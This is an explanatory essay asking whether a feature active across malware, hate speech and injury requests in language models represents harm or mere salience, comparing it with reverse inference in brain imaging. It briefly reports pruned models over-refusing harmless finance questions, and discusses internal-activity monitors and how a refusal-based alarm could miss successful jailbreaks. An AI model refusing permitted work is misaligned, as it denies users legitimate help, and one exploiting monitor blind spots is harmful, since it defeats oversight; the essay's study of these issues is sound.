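# Do different harms share one internal feature in language models? Reverse inference, salience and specificity

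## What does it mean for one feature to be active across different harms?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers look for components of the internal activity that correspond to things people can name, such as a city, a grammatical role or a bug in a program. Some of these components seem to correspond to harm. The same component becomes active when a user asks for malicious software, when a text abuses an ethnic group, and when someone wants instructions for injuring a neighbour.

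The model may have a single concept of harm that it uses in all of these cases. But the component might instead mark text as alarming, or as the kind of thing the model has learned to turn down, and neither would require a concept of harm. These possibilities are harder to tell apart than they seem, partly because of the instruments used to study the model.

### From text to features

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main components. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's, while "multi-layer perceptron" layers process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model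 computes a score for every token that might come next. The numbers it produces along the way are its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to neural activity in the human brain, and they are about as hard to read directly. GPT-2 Small, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use in experiments, has 768 activations per token at each layer.

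Looking at individual neurons does not help much, because a single one tends to play a part in many unrelated jobs. Directions work better. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in the list, and a feature is a direction that researchers treat as standing for something, such as a topic or a property of a request. To find out how active a feature is, one multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products (the result is called a dot product) and adds a constant, the bias. Anything below zero counts as zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

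f(x) = ReLU(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w the weights, b the bias, and ReLU the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a model had three numbers per token instead of 768, and a feature had the weights (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) and a bias of −1.5. A token with the activations (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) gives a dot product of 0.1 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.3, so the feature's activation is 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8. A token with (1.0, 0.5, 1.0) gives a dot product of 0.25, which the bias lowers to −1.25, so the feature is inactive. A third token with (2.5, 2.0, 0.0) also gives a dot product of 2.3 and an activation of 0.8, although its underlying activity is quite different from the first token's. A feature's activation reduces a long list of numbers to one, so the original list can't be recovered from it.

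The weights usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder computes many feature activations by the formula above, and its decoder approximates the original activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns many features but few are active at once. Joseph Bloom released twelve of these autoencoders for GPT-2 Small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has about 25,000 features, and even in the one with the most activity, only about 71 are active on an average token. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active at a time. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts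 an autoencoder should find, so its features start out unlabelled.

To build a probe, researchers instead choose a property first, such as harmfulness, collect texts with and without it, and train a simple classifier to predict the property from the model's activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe can predict the property from activity that has no causal connection to the model's output. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the model uses it.

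To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add the feature to the model's activity, or subtract it, and watch how behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Turning up a feature for scam emails could make it write one. Pruning is a blunter method that sets chosen weights in the model to zero to see which abilities disappear. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning a small set of weights sharply reduced harmful answers to a range of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) while largely preserving its other abilities. The pruned models also refused more often than they should, including on some harmless questions about personal finance,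 so harm and refusal evidently cannot be cleanly separated.

### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can carefully label 25,000 features by hand, so most labels come from another language model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a typical procedure in 2024. Researchers run a large body of text through the model under study, collect passages that activate the feature (often just the ones that activate it most), highlight the tokens where it is strongly active, and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To score the label, they give a model new passages, some of which activate the feature, and ask it to identify those passages using only the label.

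Labelling a feature from its top passages means looking for a common property in a few cases, often extreme ones, so the label can easily be wrong. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow, yet each would do well on some tests. Labels based only on the top passages also fitted the feature's weaker activity worse than labels based on its whole range. Sharkey and colleagues add that interpreters project human categories onto the passages, and that the method often yields a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. Bloom, who published pages of top passages for his own features, warned that such passages can be "very misleading".

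Better labelling models have not solved the problem. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Missed Syntax" for labels that leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature automatically labelled "third-person singular verbs" that was actually triggered by the word "Hates" in film titles. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) attributes 43.5% of its system's apparent errors to poor automatic labels in the answer key and 27% to the system itself. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which did not activate on any new text written to fit the label, though the way those texts began may explain this for three of them.

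Even an accurate label may not identify a single feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them.

On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one of Bloom's GPT-2 Small features has the machine-written labels "terms related to harm, including physical, emotional, or potential danger" and "mentions of harm, particularly in relation to various contexts and populations". The page also lists the words the feature promotes, meaning the tokens whose scores rise most when the feature's direction is fed straight into the model's final scoring step. The feature promotes forms of the word "harm" more strongly than "hurt" or "damage", even though its labels sound like a concept.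 "Harm" scores 3.87, "harms" 2.86 and "harmed" 2.15, compared with 1.65 for "hurt" and 1.61 for "damage". The feature is active on 0.021% of tokens, or roughly one in 4,800.

The feature's position in the model shows that it detects words rather than a concept. According to Neuronpedia, the autoencoder takes its input at the entrance to the first layer, before attention has moved information between tokens, so the input for each token depends only on that token and its place in the text. The feature would therefore most likely activate on "no harm done" but not on a recipe for poisoning a well that avoided "harm" and its variants. Its labels are not exactly false, since "harm" is a term related to harm, but they are not evidence that the feature represents the concept.

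Two of its neighbours are stranger. A feature one layer up is labelled "references to the word 'harm'", but it promotes "onics", "ony" and "onica", the endings that turn "harm" into "harmonics", "harmony" and "harmonica", so it seems to track a string of letters. Another, in the same autoencoder as the word detector, is labelled "words related to harm or danger" and promotes "choke", "staggered" and "bankrupt". GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini wrote these Neuronpedia labels. Both are old models by now, and a stronger one would probably identify the pattern of word endings in the first feature.

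GPT-2 Small is a poor basis for a theory of harm, and better candidates lie deeper inside larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features that are active on many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation between a user and an assistant. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, feed into these general ones, which feed into features for refusal. In one example, a user requests an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude declines because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, although it will advertise either product alone. A detector for single words could not make that distinction. However, the labels for these features, too, come from the texts that activate them, and Lindsey and colleagues call the labels very rough.

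A newer method replaces short labels with prose descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to write these descriptions and another to rebuild the activations from them. If a description mentions harm, researchers still have to determine what in the activation led the model to mention it.

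### The inference from shared activity to a concept of harm

The argument that leads from a shared feature to a concept of harm is short:

1. A feature is active for malware requests, for hate speech and for instructions to injure someone.
2. These have only harm in common.
3. Therefore, the feature represents harm.

Premise 1 is a measurement. It can be wrong, for instance if the researcher sets the threshold for "active" too low, but anyone with access to the model can check it. The argument depends mainly on Premise 2, which is a claim about everything in the texts that a network could respond to. Measuring the feature on those same texts cannot support that claim. It is also a very strong claim, since any three texts have many things in common. Researchers who chose these three because they are harmful will naturally notice the harm first.

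Taken literally, premise 2 is false. What a defender of the argument needs is the weaker claim that nothing else the texts share accounts for the activity. There are at least five other things that might:

- Salience: the feature marks text that stands out as important, charged or alarming, whether or not any harm is involved.
- Preparation to refuse: the feature is an early step towards declining the request, whatever the reason for declining.
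- Emotional tone: the feature tracks how negative or how intense the language is.
- Shared wording or format: the feature responds to surface patterns, such as violent vocabulary, "how do I" or the markers that frame a user's turn in a chat.
- Several narrow features measured as one: the model represents malware, hatred and injury separately, and the researcher's instrument lumps them together.

All of these are plausible. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of how models handle questions about dangerous biology, found that Google's Gemma 4 E2B-IT refused 65 of 75 prompts in the usual chat format and none of the same 75 without it. Some models refused questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal in the United States but not toxic, more often than questions about real biological hazards. These findings about refusal do not show that any particular feature tracks format or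 notoriety, but a feature that helps produce refusals would probably respond to both.

A small autoencoder can lump into one feature what a larger one splits into several. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in an autoencoder with one million features, two in one with four million, and eleven in one with 34 million. If harm features split in the same way, the number found in a model depends partly on the size of the autoencoder.

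More than one of the rival explanations can be true at once, but they make different predictions about new texts, so they can be tested. Templeton and colleagues ran such tests in an easier case, on a feature that was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. The feature was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on misspellings in English prose, which ruled out a general typo detector, and active on division by zero, which ruled out a detector of typos in code. When they turned the feature up on a program with no bugs, the model produced an error message. They claimed only that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, and suspected that other features cover other errors.

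Harm is less convenient to study than misspelt English, which takes only a minute to write. It takes much more thought to write a request that is seriously harmful but also dull, neutral in tone and of a kind the model would not refuse.

### Monitoring and claims about what models know

A feature that is active across different harms is of practical interest mostly for monitoring. Sharkey and colleagues discuss monitoring a model's internal activity while it is in use, much as content moderation systems monitor what people post, and argue that even shallow, correlational signals could help to catch worrying behaviour. That seems right for this purpose, because an operator can act on an alarm without understanding what triggers it.

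But where the alarm fails depends on what the feature tracks. If it tracks salience, the alarm may go off when a nurse asks about overdoses and miss a fraud written in bland business prose. An alarm based on preparation to refuse may miss requests where a jailbreak has worked, which is when the operator needs it most. How strongly a single alarm indicates harm also depends on how common harmful requests are.

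Claims about what models know depend on the same question. Saying that a model "knew that the request was harmful" is a serious claim if the model went on to comply, and a shared feature supports it only if the feature represents harm. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of the deception features they had found, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. McCann wants readers to take any statement that a model "uses a plural-noun feature" to mean that it uses one of the many features with that label. By that standard, a report that GPT-2 Small had activated a harm feature might refer to a feature that responds to injury, to bankruptcy or to the word "harmonica".

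## Why does activity in a feature or brain region not reveal what is being represented?

Brain researchers faced this problem years before anyone looked for harm features in language models. Their main instrument, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. When people in a scanner look at photographs of fearful faces, the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, reliably becomes active. Reasoning from a known task to the activity it produces is called forward inference. Reverse inference goes from the activity back to the mental process, such as concluding that participants in a new experiment are afraid because the amygdala is active. That conclusion does not follow, because learning, surprise and attention also activate the amygdala, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points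 out.

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of such arguments. One group had scanned people who could punish cheats in an economic game. They saw activity in the dorsal striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, and inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another group found more activity in the striatum of rats during suckling than during doses of cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

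Inferring reward from activity in the striatum is, as a deductive argument, the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass does not prove that it rained, because someone may have left a sprinkler on. The inference would be valid if the striatum were active when, and only when, something was rewarding. Few brain regions come close to that standard, so it is more useful to ask how strongly the activity supports the conclusion.

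### Bayes' rule

Let X be the mental process and A the activity. There are two ways to compute the probability that both occur:

P(X and A) = P(A | X) × P(X)

P(X and A) = P(X | A) × P(A)

Here P(A | X) means the probability of A given X, which is what forward inference supplies. Reverse inference needs P(X | A). Since the two right-hand sides are equal, dividing both by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(X | A) = P(A | X) × P(X) / P(A)

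Poldrack illustrates the rule with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sky is cloudy on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. Then the probability of rain on a cloudy day is 1 × 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. About a third of cloudy days are dry, even though every rainy day is cloudy.

The activity can occur with the process or without it, so P(A) is the sum of two parts, P(A | X) × P(X) and P(A | not X) × P(not X). P(A | X) is the sensitivity, the share of cases with X in which the region is active. P(A | not X) is the rate of false alarms, which is one minus the specificity. P(X) is the base rate of X, or, where nobody has counted, the researcher's prior belief about it. In these terms the rule becomes

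P(X | A) = sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A researcher who knows only that a region "responds to pain" or that a feature "responds to harm" knows roughly how often it responds when pain or harm is present (its sensitivity), but not how often it responds when pain or harm is absent, or how common pain or harm is overall.

The rule can also be written in odds. The odds of X after seeing the activity equal the odds beforehand multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). This multiplier, called the Bayes factor, measures how much the activity should change someone's odds for X, whatever odds they started with.

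Brain researchers often speak of "selectivity" instead, meaning how exclusively a region responds to one process. Poldrack defines it as the region's activity rate for that process relative to its activity rate across all tasks. A region can be highly specific without being very selective, though the two terms are easy to confuse.

### Broca's area and language

Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is the textbook language region. Pessoa (2014), in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, calls it a favourable case for reverse inference for this reason. To measure how strongly activity there indicates language, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers in September 2005. He counted the comparisons with activity inside a 20-millimetre-wide cube around a point in the area.

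| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, a sensitivity of 19%, and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons, a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. With a prior of 0.5, activity raises the probability of language to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085), or 0.69. The Bayes factor is 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention that treats factors below 3 as weak and those above 10 as strong.

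The area had a specificity of 91.5%, meaning it was inactive in that share of comparisons without language. But it was also inactive in four out of five comparisons with language, so its activity does little to distinguish the two.

A prior of 0.5 is also too high for most reverse inferences. Researchers usually use reverse inference when their task was not designed to engage the process in question, and Poldrack notes that the prior should then be fairly low. With a prior of 10%, the same activity raises the probability of language to only 20%. Even within BrainMap, where 27% of comparisons involved language, 199 of the 365 comparisons that activated Broca's area did not involve language.

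The Bayes factor rises to 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and falls to 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube, so smaller regions are more selective. The region researchers commonly call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube.

Reverse inference also depends on how finely mental processes are categorized. BrainMap sorted experiments under headings such as "attention", "memory" and "language", which are much coarser than the processes psychologists argue about. Poldrack thought that powerful reverse inference would require a detailed catalogue of mental processes, a "cognitive ontology". A data set that labels malware, hate speech and poisoning "harmful" and everything else "harmless" is about as coarse as BrainMap's headings.

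### The insula and the iPhone

On 1 October 2011 the *New York Times* published "You Love Your iPhone. Literally.", an opinion piece by the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom. Working with a neuromarketing firm, Lindstrom had scanned eight men and eight women, aged 18 to 25, while they heard or watched an iPhone ring and vibrate. The insula, a fold of tissue on each side of the brain, became active. Lindstrom associated the insula with love and compassion, and concluded that the subjects loved their phones rather than being addicted to them.

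Yarkoni (2011) replied the same day in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*. He had recently helped build Neurosynth, a database that automatically extracts results from thousands of imaging papers. In that database, the front part of the insula was active in nearly a third of all studies. Language, memory, anger, physical pain and following an experimenter's instructions all activate this region.

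That figure limits how strong the inference can be. A sensitivity can't be higher than 1, so by Bayes' rule P(X | A) can't be higher than P(X) / P(A). If a region is active in a third of studies, its activity can at most triple the probability of anything. Someone who gave love a 10% chance beforehand could go no higher than 30%, even if love always activated the insula. Single points within the insula are active somewhat less often. Poldrack, in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, puts the most frequently active point at about 20% of studies, which would allow at most a fivefold increase.

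Love does not seem to always activate the insula, either. Yarkoni quotes Poldrack as saying that the best-known imaging studies of love found activity in reward areas but not in the insula.

Yarkoni had a more ordinary explanation. A sudden sound or image is salient and draws people's attention, and the insula is heavily involved in attending to salient things. He thought any picture or sound would probably activate it. On this explanation, the scans showed that people notice a ringing iPhone. To separate love from attention, researchers would at least have to play people other sudden noises that they do not love. One reader of Yarkoni's post added that a ringing phone often means a loved one is calling, so even if people did feel love in the scanner, it might not have been for the phone.

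Three days after the article appeared, Poldrack (2011) posted the full text of a reply that he and 44 other neuroscientists had sent to the newspaper, in *NYT Letter to the Editor*. They objected that a brain region rarely corresponds to a single mental state, and that studies of decision-making link the insula more often to negative emotions than to positive ones. Some of them had already encountered this kind of inference in 2007, when an article in the same newspaper on the brains of American voters interpreted insula activity at the sight of the politician John Edwards as disgust. The newspaper had therefore presented insula activity as a sign of disgust in one article and of love in the other, though attention would explain the activity in both cases.

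Another of Yarkoni's readers spotted a weakness in the critics' figure, which is that the insula is active in a third of published studies. If researchers favour tasks that engage the insula, the database will overstate how often it is active elsewhere. Yarkoni agreed, though he thought this made no difference to the case against Lindstrom. It matters a great deal for estimating an actual probability, because false-alarm rates and base rates both depend on which cases someone chose to collect.

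### A harm feature in a test set and in traffic

Suppose a language model has a harm feature that is active on 90% of harmful prompts and 0.5% of ordinary ones, like requests for recipes or spreadsheet help. It is also active on 30% of prompts that are charged but harmless, such as a novelist's murder scene or a student's question about a massacre.

A researcher builds a test set, half of it harmful prompts and half ordinary ones. The probability that a prompt is harmful, given that the feature is active, is

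0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 0.5) = 99.4%

The researcher might reasonably be pleased with this and hand the feature to a company as an alarm. In the company's traffic, 1% of prompts are harmful, 9% are charged but harmless, and 90% are ordinary. Out of 100,000 prompts, the alarm goes off on these:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Charged but harmless | 9,000 | 2,700 |
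| Ordinary | 90,000 | 450 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,050 |

Only 900 of the 4,050 alarms are for harmful prompts, which is 22%. The feature itself has not changed at all.

The figure drops because harmful prompts are rarer in traffic than in the test set and because the harmless prompts are of a different kind. If the traffic were 1% harmful and 99% ordinary, the figure would be 65%. If the researcher had kept the test set half harmful but drawn the harmless half from real traffic, it would have been 97%. Neither change alone brings the figure near 22%. The second result is more worrying in practice, because a balanced test set can include realistic harmless prompts and still make the feature look excellent.

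The example also shows that a feature's specificity depends on which harmless prompts it is tested against. It is 99.5% against ordinary prompts, 70% against charged ones and 96.8% against the mixture in the traffic, so anyone who reports a specificity has to say which harmless cases they used.

The calculation so far gives the probability that a prompt is harmful when the feature is active. It doesn't show what the feature represents. The feature might represent harm and sometimes activate by mistake on lurid material. Or it might represent how alarming a text is, and be active more often on harmful prompts because they tend to be more alarming. Both accounts are consistent with the 90%, 30% and 0.5% used in the calculation, so both give the same 22% probability that the prompt is harmful.

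### Defences of reverse inference

Poldrack called reverse inference deductively invalid, but also said that it could supply evidence and help researchers discover mechanisms. He disowned the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), after it began to appear in peer reviews. Researchers can strengthen a reverse inference with other kinds of evidence. His 2006 article discusses an experiment on moral dilemmas in which brain activity suggested that emotion plays a part in some judgements. People also took longer to approve of acts such as pushing someone off a bridge than to condemn them, and showed the opposite pattern for less personal dilemmas. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, it supports the same conclusion without relying on brain activity.

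This defence is correct but modest, because any Bayes factor above 1 counts as evidence, and the factor for Broca's area was only 2.3.

The philosopher Adina Roskies goes further. She argues that critics have maligned reverse inference too much and that forward inference is more problematic than they recognise, according to UC Irvine's talk announcement, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025). The second claim has some merit. To find out which regions a process activates, researchers usually compare two tasks that are supposed to differ only in that process, but the tasks often differ in other ways. Likewise, the 90% in the example above is informative about harm only if the harmful prompts do not also differ from the others in length, tone or vocabulary. But unreliable forward probabilities also make reverse inference unreliable, because Bayes' rule takes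 them as inputs.

Other defenders try to do without base rates. *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani's survey of the debate, describes the philosopher Edouard Machery's argument that reverse inference should compare likelihoods. Researchers name two hypotheses and ask which one makes the observed activity more probable. They don't have to give a prior probability for either hypothesis, which is an advantage because the prior is usually the number they know least about.

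How strongly activity supports a hypothesis depends heavily on the rival hypothesis it is compared with. In the harm example, activity is 180 times as probable if the prompt is harmful as it is if the prompt is ordinary (0.9 / 0.005), but only three times as probable as it is if the prompt is charged but harmless (0.9 / 0.3). Both ratios are correct, and a paper that reported only the first would contain no false statement. Philosophers of science call this the "best of a bad lot" problem, because the best-supported hypothesis may have been compared only with weak alternatives. The objection came up in the dispute over pain and the anterior cingulate cortex, and it applies to any study that compares harmful prompts only with ordinary ones.

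Calzavarini and Cevolani also point out that some researchers measure the strength of a reverse inference by the final probability and others by the Bayes factor, without discussing the choice. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In the traffic example, the Bayes factor of 28 counts as strong evidence, yet the prompt is still probably harmless.

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, argues that reverse inference can be much stronger when the researcher knows what task the participants were doing. There may be only a few processes within that task that could plausibly have activated the region, so what the region does in other tasks matters less. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* relies on this argument. It compares physicists' brain activity when they process statements that conflict with correct science and statements that fit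 it, and interprets the difference as a sign of mental processes such as inhibition. However, it describes this interpretation as a hypothesis that still has to meet a higher standard of proof.

Poldrack did not dispute Hutzler's analysis, but he objected that researchers seldom use reverse inference in this way. They use it when a region is unexpectedly active in a task where they don't know what to expect.

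Knowing the setting can also weaken an inference. If the harm feature monitored a service where 99% of prompts were ordinary, an alarm would have a 65% chance of being correct. On a crisis line where 1% of messages were harmful and the rest were charged but harmless, the chance would be 3%. A deeper problem is that Hutzler's defence relies on data from a single task, so it cannot establish that one feature represents harm in malware requests, racist abuse and plans to injure someone.

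Calzavarini and Cevolani's proposal seems to me the most useful for a field at this stage. They distinguish two uses of reverse inference. In strong reverse inference, researchers accept a conclusion because it explains the activity better than the available alternatives, while in weak reverse inference they take the conclusion as something to investigate.

One of Calzavarini and Cevolani's examples closely resembles the case of a shared harm feature. Genon and colleagues found that one part of the premotor cortex was active in tasks involving long-term memory, imagined scenes and deception. They guessed that a single, more abstract operation underlay all three, and later suggested that it might be sequence processing. Calzavarini and Cevolani regard this as a legitimate creative step, and Genon and colleagues presented it as speculation.

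A label for a feature or brain region can be so abstract that it fits anything. Pessoa discusses a proposal that one region of the temporal lobe, which responds to written words and animal shapes among other things, performs "sensorimotor integration". He accepts that a region may have a single function at some level of description, but warns that the level must not be as vague as "cognitive function". "Harm" is less vague than that, but someone who finds a feature that is active on malware, insults and bankruptcy can always fall back on the label "bad things", and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

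### Decoding

Activity in a single brain region is weak evidence of what is being represented, partly because each region takes part in so many processes. Many researchers have therefore turned to decoding, in which they train a classifier to recognise a mental state from a pattern of activity across many voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. Kamitani and Tong, for example, showed people stripes tilted one way or the other and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. They then showed both sets of stripes at once and asked people to attend to one. The classifier identified the attended set with nearly 80% accuracy. A probe on a language model works in much the same way.

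*How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* presents decoding as a step towards "principled reverse inference". Del Pinal and Nathan, in *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish inferences based on patterns from the older kind based on locations. Decoding is appealing because the classifier learns from the experiment at hand, so researchers don't have to rely on other studies for a region's supposed function.

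Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, argues that decoding solves only half of the problem. Predictive reverse inference treats activity as a reliable sign of a mental process, much as doctors use a blood marker to diagnose diabetes. Functional reverse inference also claims that the activity carries out the process. Decoding can be very good at prediction, but a region may predict a process merely because it tends to be active at the same time as the region that carries it out.

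Classifiers use any information that improves their predictions. *What Decoding Can't Do* (Weiskopf, 2021) cites a study that decoded the processing of rewards and punishments from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. It is unlikely that all of that tissue has the function of processing rewards.

A classifier's weights also don't show where the information is. Suppose region A carries a signal plus some background noise, and region B carries only the same noise at half the strength. The best classifier computes A − 2B, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. Region B therefore gets twice the weight of region A, even though it carries no information about the signal. Weiskopf describes a published example with the same outcome. Critics have replied that such cases arise only when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Weiskopf answers that researchers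 often don't know whether it is.

The weights can also change from one training run to the next. In one study that Weiskopf discusses, settings that made the pattern of weights more reproducible lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 72% to 50%.

A classifier's success on a new task does not by itself show what the activity represents. Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from activity in the parietal lobe whether people were moving their eyes left or right, and it was about 70% accurate. They then applied it, unaltered, to scans of the same people doing arithmetic, counting "right" as addition and "left" as subtraction. It was correct about 55% of the time (61% for addition and 49% for subtraction). Knops and colleagues concluded that the region takes part in computations behind both eye movements and arithmetic. Weiskopf objects that the activity might indicate an eye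 movement, some component of addition, or a more abstract operation common to both, and that the transfer does not show which. There would be the same uncertainty about what a probe detects if it were trained on malware and then recognised hate speech, even with far better accuracy.

Weiskopf advises using decoding to find places worth investigating, and then checking whether the information there affects behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson did something similar with pictures of living and non-living things. They could decode the distinction throughout the ventral visual stream, the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects, but activity in only some of those regions also correlated with how quickly people sorted the pictures.

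## Does the brain's response to pain reflect pain or salience?

The closest precedent for a shared harm feature is a group of brain regions that respond to pain. Many researchers took the activity in these regions to be the brain's representation of pain. Others thought it was a reaction to anything that stands out, painful or not. This disagreement led to a long series of experiments, some of which tried to vary pain while holding salience constant.

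### The pain matrix

Nociceptors are nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure and chemicals that can damage the body. Nociception is the resulting activity in the nervous system, while pain is the conscious experience. Either can occur without the other. When experimenters stimulate nociceptors, for instance by heating the skin with a laser, brain scans show activity in the thalamus, the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices (which process touch), the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Researchers call these regions the "pain matrix".

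The name "pain matrix" comes from the "neuromatrix" that Ronald Melzack proposed in 1989, but Melzack considered pain only one of many experiences the network could produce. According to *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the "pain matrix"* (Mouraux, Diukova and colleagues, 2011), later researchers added the word "pain", and with it the assumption that the network is specific to pain. Some held that pain arises from the pattern of activity across the whole network. Others held that each region has its own role, with the somatosensory cortices representing the sensory side of pain and the anterior cingulate representing its unpleasantness.

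Researchers took the activity to reflect pain mainly because it appears reliably when people are in pain and grows with the intensity of pain they report. Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues (2011), in *The pain matrix reloaded*, add that distracting people can reduce both their pain and the activity. Because of such findings, researchers have treated the activity as evidence that minimally conscious patients feel pain, and some have offered it as evidence in legal cases.

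The first reason concerns only sensitivity. The second is better, because a region that merely happened to be active during pain would not be expected to follow its intensity. But a hotter laser pulse is also more salient, so an experiment that varies only the heat can't distinguish a region that tracks pain from one that tracks salience.

### Pain, touch, sound and light

Mouraux and colleagues compared painful stimuli with harmless ones that stood out about as much. They scanned 14 healthy volunteers while giving them 32 brief stimuli of each of four kinds, in an unpredictable order. All the stimuli came from the right-hand side, so differences in location could not explain the results. The volunteers also rated the salience of each kind, meaning how strongly it captured their attention.

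| Stimulus | What participants perceived | Mean salience rating |
|---|---|---|
| Laser pulse on the foot | A painful pinprick | 6.1 |
| Electrical pulse at the ankle | Tingling, not painful | 5.2 |
| Loud tone | A sound from the right | 5.1 |
| White disc on a screen | A flash above the foot | 5.0 |

All four kinds of stimulus activated the thalamus, the secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate. The foot area of the primary somatosensory cortex responded to both the laser and the electrical pulse, but not to the tone or the disc. Only a few small patches responded to the laser alone, and most of these were at the edges of areas that responded to all four.

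Stimuli rated as more salient produced larger responses. Across all four kinds of stimulus, the ratings accounted for 50% of the variation in response size in the anterior cingulate, 47% in the front of the insula and 38% in the secondary somatosensory cortex.

On average, the laser produced a larger response in these regions than the electrical pulse did, but participants had also rated the laser as slightly more salient, so the difference could reflect either pain or salience. Mouraux and colleagues therefore divided the participants by how salient they had found each stimulus. Among those who had found the laser less salient than the harmless stimuli, it also produced a smaller response than those stimuli did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the regions respond mainly to pain, although each group contained only seven people.

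The network's response to tones and flashes could still have been related to pain, because participants knew that a painful pulse might arrive at any moment, and the tones and flashes may have made them anticipate one. In a second experiment, 14 other volunteers heard 576 sounds and received no painful stimuli. Of these sounds, 70% were the same tone, 15% were a higher tone that required them to press a button, and 15% were odd noises such as a whistle. The rare sounds activated much of the same network more strongly than the common tone did.

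These results show that most of the response is not specific to pain, at the resolution of fMRI. The brain could still have some pain-specific activity, and Mouraux and colleagues say it must, since people can easily tell a burn from a loud noise. Single-cell recordings in animals have found neurons that respond only to noxious stimuli, scattered among more numerous neurons that also respond to harmless touch. fMRI averages activity over cubes about three millimetres wide, so it cannot separate the two populations.

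### A system for detecting salient events

Legrain and colleagues proposed that the network responds to salience rather than specifically to pain. On their account, it detects salient events through any of the senses, turns attention towards them and prepares a reaction. Pain activates it strongly because painful events are nearly always salient.

The best evidence for the salience view comes from a 2008 experiment by Iannetti and colleagues. They gave people three identical laser pulses, one second apart, at four different intensities, and recorded the brain's electrical response from the scalp. The response to the first pulse grew with the pain that people reported. The second and third pulses hurt just as much, but the response to them was much smaller and no longer followed the pain ratings. The difference was that people knew the later pulses were coming. This method differs from fMRI,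 but other studies trace these electrical responses to many of the regions that fMRI shows responding to pain.

This experiment is more informative than testing another harmless stimulus would be, because the repeated pulses show that the network's response can fall while the pain stays the same. Tones and flashes show only that the network can respond without pain.

However, the salience account is closer to the pain reading than it first sounds. Legrain and colleagues suggest that the network acts as a defensive system that signals potential threats to the body. Such a network would be closely related to pain, though not specific to it.

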